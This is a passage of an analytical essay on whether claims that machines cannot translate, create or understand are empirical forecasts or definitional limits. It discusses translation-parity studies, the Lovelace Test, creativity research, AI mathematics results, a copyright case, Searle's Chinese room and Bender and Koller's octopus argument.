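A definition played some part in ALPAC's argument. ALPAC took "machine translation" to mean getting from a source text to a useful translation without human translation or editing. This is a *process condition*, a requirement on how a result is produced, not on the result itself. The committee could therefore report that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text", although the Air Force was using corrected machine output at the time. The statement is correct under that definition, but a reader who skips the definition could easily conclude that the machines had produced nothing. A system whose raw output was useful would have refuted the statement.

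Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation had failed. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions had projects in the field. But Hutchins thinks people exaggerate the report's effect. Projects at three universities had ended between 1962 and 1964, before the committee reported, and the one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. He adds that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies that read Russian, and ignored those of international business.

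The committee had made an economic judgment about one customer at 1966 prices, but many people took it as a limit on what machines could do. The number of Russian translators looking for work in Washington in 1965 would have been very little help in forecasting machine translation in 1990.

### Two definitions of human parity

In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, offered two definitions:

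1. A machine has achieved parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one.
2. A machine has achieved parity if people's scores for its translations of a test set do not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from their scores for human translations.

They adopted the second, an *operational definition*, which defines a term by the measurement that decides whether it applies. Bar-Hillel had not given one for "high quality."

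The test sentences came from the 2017 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one translation at a time, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a commissioned human translation 68.5, which was not a statistically significant difference. Google's online service averaged 54.1. The contest's own human translation averaged 62.1, so a machine could match one human translator and beat another. Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the translations were error-free or that the result would hold for other languages and subjects.

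The second definition makes parity easier to reach with a small experiment, which can miss a real difference. Suppose that judges prefer the human translation in 60% of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, that is 12 to 8, a split that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.5), so the machine has parity. With 200, it is 120 to 80, which chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.006), so the machine doesn't have parity. Microsoft had collected more than 1,800 ratings for each system, so its critics focused on who the judges were and what they had seen.

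### Testing the claim again

Microsoft published its data, and two groups used it within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that evaluators miss mistakes when they see only single sentences. They hired professional translators and showed them the human and machine versions side by side, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. Some compared both versions with the Chinese, and others judged only the English. The table shows how often they preferred the human version, excluding ties.

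| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Only the 46% is consistent with parity, and it comes from the condition closest to Microsoft's. In the other three conditions, the preference for the human version was significant. One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated each sentence without seeing the rest and called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", an inconsistency that a judge can't notice when seeing one sentence at a time.

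In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found another problem, which was that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had first been written in English. The contest's organizers had them translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier to translate again. Five judges ranked translations of 49 articles, with the neighbouring sentences in view. The human translation was significantly better for articles first written in Chinese, while the machine translation was slightly but not significantly better for those first written in English.

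The judges' training mattered too. On the articles first written in Chinese, the two professional translators clearly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's, while the three bilingual researchers without translation training showed no significant preference. Crowd workers may also have missed differences that the translators noticed.

WMT's organizers then fixed some of these faults. In 2019 they used only original texts and showed sentences in order, and their results still suggested parity in two language directions and better-than-human translation in a third. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, retested all three on twenty articles each, with professional translators among the judges:

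- From English into Russian, translators preferred the human version by 42% to 34%, which refuted the claim of parity.
- From English into German, they preferred it by 37% to 35%. That is too close to call, so the machine was not better than the human translator, but parity stood.
- From German into English there were two human versions. The translators rated the machine level with one and clearly below the other.

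The last result shows that "human parity" is incomplete unless it specifies which human translator is meant. Toral counted that claim as refuted because the WMT judges had used the weaker human translation as a model answer, and the better one had probably lost marks for differing from it.

This dispute over a definition was productive, unlike the one about whether Deep Blue really played chess. The critics did change the standard after a machine had met it, and Läubli and colleagues said they expected human translators to be better. But people read whole articles, so a test on shuffled sentences has poor construct validity, and that objection would have held whatever the machine scored. The critics also applied the new conditions to human translators, and their predictions could have failed. One claim of parity did survive. The German result also counts against Bar-Hillel's 1962 forecast,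 since other translators judged a fully automatic translation equal to a human translator's, not merely close to it.

### Current results

Since then the human translations in the WMT contests have lost their lead. In some language pairs annotators mark every error in each system's output and in the human translation that serves as the reference. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected these annotations. In 2022 and 2023 the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none of three:

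| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human reference |
|---|---|
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 |

They also cite the findings of WMT's 2025 contest as evidence that systems based on large language models can match or exceed human translation on standard tests.

Their subtitle says that human references "are no longer the best translation". That is true of these references, but a reference is only the work that one translator delivered to the organizers. The 2023 Chinese to English reference had errors in 87% of its segments and ranked 12th of 16, which reflects the quality of that translation more than what a good translator can do. The figures support the claim that machines match ordinary professional work in widely used languages, which is close to what Bar-Hillel meant by an average human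 translator.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) got very different results with the Last Translation Benchmark, which they built to find out what translation systems still get wrong. Contributors sent in 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct translation and written rules for spotting a particular mistake. An example normally qualified only if at least eight of ten systems failed it. Of 911 selected examples, the best of 29 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed between 37% and 44%, depending on which language model applied the rules. Google Translate passed fewer than 4%.

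As with ARC-AGI, these scores are low partly because of how the examples were chosen, and the benchmark's creators do not present them as estimates of everyday quality. When bilingual annotators rated a sample without seeing the rules, Gemini's translations averaged 77 out of 100 and the human ones 81. When they could see the rules, the averages were 68 and 91. Many of the mistakes are evidently easy to miss until someone points them out.

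Documented tests of the pen sentence on recent systems are hard to find, and such a test would now prove little. The sentence is so famous that it may be in a system's training data, along with the explanation, and a correct answer could then be the kind of trick that Bar-Hillel ruled out. His own advice, to try the next example, is better. The benchmark contains a similar sentence: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and any reader can work out that these two are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated them as women.

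These models probably contain the fact that men hold men's records. When Zouhar and colleagues showed language models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some rules give away the answer, so the 90% overstates what the models can do unaided, but the increase suggests that they often fail to identify a fact they already have as relevant. This failure was the less famous half of Bar-Hillel's objection. Giving a machine the encyclopedia he called chimerical has turned out to be easier than getting it to draw the right inference whenever a person would, which is still not fully solved.

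The other failures vary a great deal by language and by kind of text:

| What is difficult | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with little written material | "What's your name?" in Sandawe, a language of Tanzania | One model declined to translate it, and another asked about a rabbit |
| Old poetry | A classical Telugu verse, into modern Telugu | All the models garbled it |
| Social conventions | A Korean seller calls an elderly customer "grandmother" | Most models made them relatives |
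| Tone of voice | A recording of sarcastic praise in German | Two models took the praise as sincere |
| Words that should stay as they are | An Italian asks how to say "formaggio" in English | Most models wrote "How do you say cheese in English?" |

Words with several meanings, the problem Bar-Hillel started from, appear in 946 of the 3,456 examples. The benchmark does not measure how often such words cause mistakes in ordinary documents. Sceptics can easily use it to make a forecast, because the first release is fixed, the rules are public and human translators can pass them. Anyone who expects these failures to last needs to add only a pass rate and a date.

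## Creativity: limits that depend on how a work was made

The ALPAC committee counted a translation as the machine's only if no human translator or editor had worked on it, which was easy to check. People who say that machines cannot be creative often set conditions on how a work was made too, but theirs can be much harder to check. In a 1949 lecture quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Nobody could tell from the sonnet alone whether it met that condition.

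A condition on how a work is made sets a definitional limit when nothing a machine does could meet it, for example when a human being has to do the work. A claim can include such a condition and still be empirical. "No program will write a bestseller without human editing" could turn out false next year, and people could check by looking at the editing records. Jefferson's condition is harder to classify, because people haven't agreed on what would show that a machine had felt something.

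### Three readings of Lovelace's remark

The oldest process condition in the debate comes from Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The notes appeared in 1843, although Turing dated them to 1842. Lovelace wrote that the Engine could not "originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This could mean at least three things:

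1. A machine produces nothing new.
2. A machine produces nothing that its designers could not foresee.
3. A machine produces nothing that is its own.

Lovelace cannot have meant that the Engine would produce nothing new. In the same notes, she explained that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out. She also imagined people inventing mathematical series at random and running them through the Engine, which would give results "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining".

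One version of the objection is that machines can never do anything "really new." Turing replied by asking who could be sure that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He preferred the version that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it directly. He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way. He thought people overlooked this because they assumed that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also had a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn from its outputs how to predict the next one.

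If a program uses no outside information or chance, its designers could have foreseen every answer by carrying out its steps by hand. But "foresee" then means "compute", and the claim no longer rules out anything a forecaster would care about, such as a proof that people had failed to find for a century.

Turing expected his critic to object that his surprise came from his own creative act and was no credit to the machine. This is the third reading, on which a machine's work is never its own. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act, and he thought the argument led back to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that biology and inheritance may constrain people much as a program constrains a computer. Denying machines credit for their work because they are constrained may therefore also mean denying it to people.

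Lovelace may have meant to describe only the Analytical Engine. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that the Engine could originate anything. But he pointed out that the Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any digital computer. If some digital computer can originate something, a large and fast enough Engine could have done so too.

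### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. They thought the Turing test rewarded trickery, and wanted to know instead whether a program's designer could account for what it did. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, gives the conditions. A program passes if and only if:

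1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from processes the program can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced the output by appeal to its "architecture, knowledge-base, and core functions".

The designer may freeze the program and inspect it, and may take months or even a couple of years over the explanation.

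Two examples show how strict Bringsjord meant this to be. In the first, a theorem-proving program settles a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades, and journalists write about "brilliant" and "creative" machines. The program fails because its designer can explain the result by its knowledge base (the encoded problem), its architecture (a search procedure) and its core functions (rules of inference). The second is BRUTUS, a story-writing program he built with Ferrucci. It could write "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns", but only because Ferrucci had programmed a grammar for bizarre comparisons and a list of bizarre modifiers to use in them.

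Whether a program passes the Lovelace Test therefore depends partly on what its designers know. A program that passes would later fail if someone worked out how it produced its story, even though the program and the story had not changed. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that no program can pass, since anyone able to build one could explain its output given enough time. On this view, even a program that learns would fail, because its designers could work out which data led to the result. If the critics are right, the forecast "no machine will pass the Lovelace Test" is true regardless of what machines write.

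Large neural networks make this harder to judge. Their developers set billions of parameters by training rather than by hand, and usually cannot explain in any detail why a network wrote one sentence and not another. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity and examines which common properties of networks are enough to produce each, so the claim that nobody can explain a network's output can mean more than one thing.

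Whether these networks pass depends on what counts as an explanation. For the theorem prover, Bringsjord accepted a general description of how the program works. An engineer can describe a language model in the same way, by saying that training set its numbers and that it uses them to choose one word after another. If that is enough, the model fails, and so would any other program whose workings somebody can outline. If the explanation has to show why a story has its particular twist, nobody can yet give one for most of what language models write, so the models pass easily. They would pass even with a dull email, because the conditions don't require the output to be good.

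Bringsjord accepted part of this in an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He agreed that neural networks are black boxes and so could be said to meet one of his criteria. But he denied that they pass, because the tasks they had learned, such as playing Go or keeping a car in its lane, were simple and people could already define them exactly. The 2001 conditions don't mention how simple the task is. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) also judged that networks were closer to passing, but it added the requirement that a machine be able to tell itself apart from its creator and claim the work as its own. Both changes look like the AI effect, although each has some reason behind it.

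Bringsjord also said in the interview that a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, provided that somebody verified that the program held no stored novel or passages. This condition concerns how the novel was made, and people with access to the program and its training data can check it. But "of the right sort" still needs a standard before his statement becomes a prediction that could fail.

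Riedl proposed a different test, Lovelace 2.0, that ignores how the work was made. An evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The program must then convince the evaluator that its work meets all the requirements. The work does not have to be beautiful, or better than what an unskilled person could make.

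Each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds one at a time until the program fails. If three evaluators first see it fail at 5, 8 and 11 requirements, its score is (5 + 8 + 11) ÷ 3 = 8. Riedl calls this score the mean number of challenges passed, but it averages the first failures, so it is one too high. He reported in 2014 that no story generator could pass. That was an empirical claim, and today's chatbots write the talking-cat story in seconds. Someone who thinks the credit belongs to the programmers will say his test addresses a different question.

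### What each definition of creativity rules out

Psychologists have mostly defined creativity by its products. The view that creativity requires originality and effectiveness dates to the 1950s, according to *The Standard Definition of Creativity* by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger (2012). An effective work is useful, fitting or valuable. This definition lets people judge an anonymous cave painting, or a proof in an unsigned letter, without knowing anything about its maker. It also applies equally to people and machines. Under this definition, a single machine-made work that is original and effective refutes the claim that machines cannot be creative.

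But luck can also produce such a work. If a painter knocks over a pot and the spill looks wonderful, most people would hesitate to call the spill creative, though they might call the painter's decision to keep it creative. Runco later proposed adding intention and authenticity to the definition, in *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity to Account for the Artificial Creativity of AI* (2023). He had come to think that AI could produce original and effective things, but that its creativity was only artificial.

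It is reasonable to require intention, since people use it to tell a discovery from an accident, but which works this excludes depends on the test for intention. If intention means setting a goal, dropping attempts that do not serve it and revising the rest, an observer can check a program's records for it. If it means consciously meaning something by the work, no agreed observation would settle whether a program has it, and people who deny that machines are conscious will reject every poem a machine writes. Authenticity, roughly being true to oneself, raises the same difficulty, because one first has to decide whether a program has a self.

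In *A Philosopher Argues That an AI Can't Be an Artist*, Sean Dorrance Kelly (2019) considers how society receives a work as well as who made it. His main example is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who gave up the traditional system of keys. Plenty of people can write music that breaks the rules, but Kelly thinks we count Schoenberg as a great innovator because others could find in his music a new vision of how things should be, one that responded to the world they lived in. Unlike the standard definition, this explains why so little new and competent work matters to anybody.

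Kelly's view seems to imply a prediction that no community will take up a machine's work in this way. But he allowed that people might come to treat machine creativity as a substitute for their own, and said they would then have lost track of the role creativity plays in being human. He would therefore not accept widespread admiration as a counterexample.

| What creativity requires | What would refute "no machine is creative" |
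|---|---|
| Originality and effectiveness | One machine-made work with both |
| Intention as well, shown by planning and revision | Such a work, with records of how the program made it |
| Intention as well, in the sense of conscious meaning | Nothing that people now agree on |
| Social standing, as Kelly understands it | No work, and apparently no amount of admiration |

### Changing the label and hiding it

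Experiments with labels show that ordinary people, as well as philosophers, care how a work was made. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed about 150 people 30 paintings, all made by AI, and labelled each at random as the work of a person or of AI. People rated the paintings higher when they thought a person had made them. The label made more difference to how profound and valuable a painting seemed than to how beautiful it seemed or how much people liked it.

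Readers rate creative writing lower when told that AI produced it, and this penalty seems to be persistent. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, and found that disclosure lowered ratings by about 6% on average. They tried many ways of reducing the effect, with little success.

Some of the lower ratings may not reflect prejudice. Someone who thinks a painting is profound only if a person is telling us something through it can conclude from the label that a machine-made painting is not profound. The lower ratings for beauty are harder to defend in this way, since both groups saw the same colours and shapes.

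In blind comparisons, people judge works without being told who or what made them. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared poems by ten well-known English-language poets, from Chaucer to a living writer, with poems ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of each, which they used without selecting the best. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five real and five imitation poems and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the five poems least often judged to be human were all by human poets.

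In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems after being told that the poems were by a person, that they were by AI, or nothing about who wrote them. The AI poems got higher ratings overall, but people rated a poem lower when told it was by AI, whoever had actually written it. Porter and Machery suggest that readers who are not experts like the AI poems because they are easier to follow, and mistake the difficulty of human poems for incoherence produced by AI. A poetry editor might fairly object that the experiment measured the readers' judgment rather than the quality of the poems.

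Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) addressed that objection in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. AI models wrote short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors, as did students and graduates of writing programmes. Without knowing the source of each passage, 159 readers, some of them trained writers, chose between pairs of passages. When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, trained writers preferred the model's writing (an odds ratio of 1.87). The first result therefore did not show that experts would always prefer human writing.

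The publisher in the section on testable predictions forecast that no program's novel will sell to people who do not know its origin. The blind comparisons are evidence against this, although a short passage is much easier to write than a novel. If bookshops had to label machine-written novels, a forecaster would also have to allow for the penalty from the label. Neither kind of experiment can show that a program is an artist in Kelly's sense.

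### Mathematics

Mathematics is a better test than poetry in one respect, because a proof's correctness does not depend on how readers feel about its author. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* dates the remark to January 2026 and calls his view obsolete by May. Like Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess, the remark described results so far and would soon have failed as a forecast.

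In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart and had been open since 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). Within a week, human researchers adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. This is the sort of evidence that the standard definition of creativity requires, because other mathematicians found the idea both new to them and useful.

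On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result for roughly one in eleven. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both used a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics, though he thought the two problems "could not be farther apart".

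Sauer says that mathematicians are commonly thought to have only a few tricks each, which they apply again and again. So if a sceptic calls the model's work uncreative because it only reused Sauer's trick in an unexpected place, the same objection applies to a good deal of admired human mathematics. Turing had made much the same point about work that grows out of what a person was taught.

By December the results included some of the best-known problems in the subject. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. AI systems solved some of the 32 alone, and people solved others with heavy AI help.

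djbinder also tested whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, and found that they made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share for AI in OpenAI's release, 78 of 372, or 21%. These figures weigh against a popular way of playing down AI results, which is to say that they are mainly counterexamples and that a fast machine might find one by trying many numbers, while a proof has to cover every case.

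The claim about counterexamples was worth making because it could be checked, and it turned out to be wrong. It was also a doubtful guide to creativity, because the disproof of the unit distance conjecture was a counterexample and people valued it for its technique.

People still disagree about whose ideas these were. OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, the kind of gap Mossel complained about.

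Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. Epoch AI relies heavily on the authors' accounts to judge this. It did not count one solved problem because an author said it would be "practically impossible" to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.

That condition is strict but not definitional, since a clear enough record would satisfy it. It can still change the outcome of a forecast. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A forecaster who had predicted a proof with AI's help was right, but whether a prediction of a proof *by* AI was right depends on who had the core ideas and how the question was worded.

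None of these results counts against the Lovelace Test as Bringsjord applied it to theorem provers. His example, published 25 years earlier, already allowed for such results, much as Searle's argument about Deep Blue allowed for any score.

### Human authorship in copyright law

US copyright law imposes an openly definitional condition on how a work is made. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture made by a system he had built and called the Creativity Machine. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he named the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it because no human had created it.

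Thaler sued and lost in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where a federal appeals court held in 2025 that a human being must be the author of a work in the first instance. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the court had to decide what the word meant (Knobbe Martens, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal. The ruling therefore stands, but the Court could still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

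In copyright law, "a computer cannot be an author" is a rule about how a work was made, not a prediction about what computers will make. Thaler lost because the court assumed that the machine had made the picture on its own. He might have won if he had played a larger part in making it, but the quality of the picture made no difference. The rule gives people who use AI a reason to stress their own contribution when they apply for copyright.

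## Understanding: limits that grant the machine every behaviour

The courts denied that Thaler's machine was an author without criticizing its picture. *Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), makes the best-known argument that computers cannot understand language. Searle likewise accepted that a program might answer questions as well as any person, and denied only that it would understand them.

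### The Chinese room

Searle was replying to claims about programs like Roger Schank's at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that question correctly because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said such a program literally understood the story. Searle called their view *strong AI*, the claim that a computer with the right program is a mind and not merely a useful tool for studying minds.

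Searle imagined himself in a room, an example he later adapted to chess, with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. The symbols that people pass in are questions about a story involving a hamburger, and the ones he passes back are answers, but he doesn't know this. In time his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, though he still has no idea what the story is about.

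1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. The man in the room does the same, and he understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program.

No conversation with the Chinese room could count against Searle's conclusion, because he assumes from the start that the conversation goes perfectly. The conclusion follows from what he means by "understand" and "program", so it is a definitional limit, like his later claim that Deep Blue didn't play chess. Someone who accepts the whole argument has no reason to change any forecast about what programs will write, translate or solve.

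The limit also covers fewer machines than its reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it as an attempt to show that digital computers can never understand language or think. But Searle thought that machines could obviously think, because people are machines, and that an artificial machine could too if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. He wrote that whether Martians made of different stuff could think was "an empirical question", like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. The comparison makes his view look more testable than it is. A chemist can test for photosynthesis by looking for sugar and oxygen, but Searle offers no such test for understanding and has already ruled out conversation as evidence.

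He had presented the argument to AI researchers before publishing it, and collected their replies:

| Reply | Searle's answer |
|---|---|
| The man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does | He could memorize the rules, work outdoors and still understand nothing |
| A robot with a camera and limbs would understand | The camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols |
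| A program that simulated every neuron of a Chinese speaker would understand | A man could run the same simulation by turning taps on water pipes |
| We judge other people by their behaviour, so we should judge machines the same way | The question is what understanding is, not how we detect it |

The systems reply is the hardest for Searle to dismiss. Its defenders can say that once the man has memorized the rules, his head contains a second system that understands Chinese, although he does not. Searle answered that this system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That answer assumes what he was supposed to prove, which is also his complaint about the other side. The two sides seem to have different intuitions about the case, and no experiment on a program would settle their disagreement.

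If a robot acted just like a person, Searle would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to think it had a mind, until he learned that it ran on a formal program. So even for Searle, behaviour is evidence of a mind, though facts about how the robot works can override that evidence.

### A table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave a cleaner example of how the inner workings could matter. Two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because the words and the time are both limited. In his example, a huge team of programmers picks out and stores every conversation in which the second party always says something sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one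 at random and types its next line.

This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Credit for any clever pun it made would belong to the programmer who had thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we stop calling him a genius when we learn how he does it. Block concluded that he wasn't giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since we already let facts about method overrule an impressive performance. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

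Nobody could build the machine. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, with about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. That is fair, but it also limits what a forecaster can learn from the example. A real program that copes with an hour of unexpected questions cannot be a complete table of conversations, so it must have some more economical method. Whether that method amounts to understanding is a further question.

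### Three predictions drawn from Searle

Armstrong and colleagues agreed that the Chinese room sets no limit on performance. They nevertheless found three predictions in the intuitions and side arguments that surround it:

1. Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
2. The approach that dominated AI in 1980, which applied logical rules to symbols with labels like "red" and "block", will not succeed, because its supporters mistake the labels for understanding.
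3. Other things being equal, a project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions in a program.

In 2014 they judged the first two predictions correct and said it was too early to judge the third. Their evidence for the first two was that researchers had moved away from the old approach. This supports the second prediction well enough but hardly supports the first, because "may help" rules out very little, and the systems that replaced hand-written rules came much more from data and computing power than from philosophy.

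Armstrong and colleagues reached the third prediction by imagining two teams racing to build a machine that passes the Turing test, one using ordinary programs and the other using brain-like parts. On Searle's view, only the second team's machine could really understand. Armstrong and colleagues added the assumption that understanding is harder to fake than to have. Searle did not need this assumption, since the man in his room fakes understanding perfectly.

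The programmers have since won the race. GPT-4.5, which runs on ordinary chips, passed the version of the test described earlier, and no machine made of brain-like parts has come close. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because other things were not equal. Companies have spent vastly more on software than anyone has spent on building computers from brain-like parts. GPT-4.5 is a neural network, and its design owes something to neurons, but it simulates them in a program. Searle meant his water-pipe example to show that simulating neurons isn't enough, so anyone who relies on his intuition cannot count GPT-4.5 as a success for the second team.

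### The octopus

Searle's critics had to search his paper for predictions, but the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made explicit predictions in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), alongside a claim that is close to definitional.

They call anything observable about language *form*, such as marks on a page. *Meaning* is the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to get across, which they call communicative intents. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, then meaning is a set of pairs:

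*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Understanding an expression means getting from it to the right intent. The intent concerns something outside language, such as an actual window in the case of "Open the window!" They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Because its training data contains expressions but not intents, they conclude that it "cannot in principle" learn meaning.

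To illustrate this, they imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has no idea what to say.

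Searle assumed that the man in the room would never give himself away. Bender and Koller think the octopus eventually will, and they write that any system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This is an empirical limit. They gave several cases:

| What a system trained only on form cannot do | How the prediction stands |
|---|---|
| Suggest improvements to a new device, or help someone fight off a bear | Disputed, because chatbots can do both but have had other training too |
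| Run a program after seeing only Java code | Disputed, because much published code includes examples of inputs and outputs |
| Answer questions about a photo after seeing text and photos separately | Open, because most systems that do this have seen text and pictures paired |
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | Refuted |

In the last case, which comes from an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the sum to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and got answers including seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that the sum was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

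By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, a much larger model that learned in the same way. After seeing a few solved examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. Memory doesn't explain this, because the researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The model also made mistakes like forgetting to carry a one, as a child might. A version with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion solved only about half of the two-digit problems, so tests on smaller models would have given little warning.

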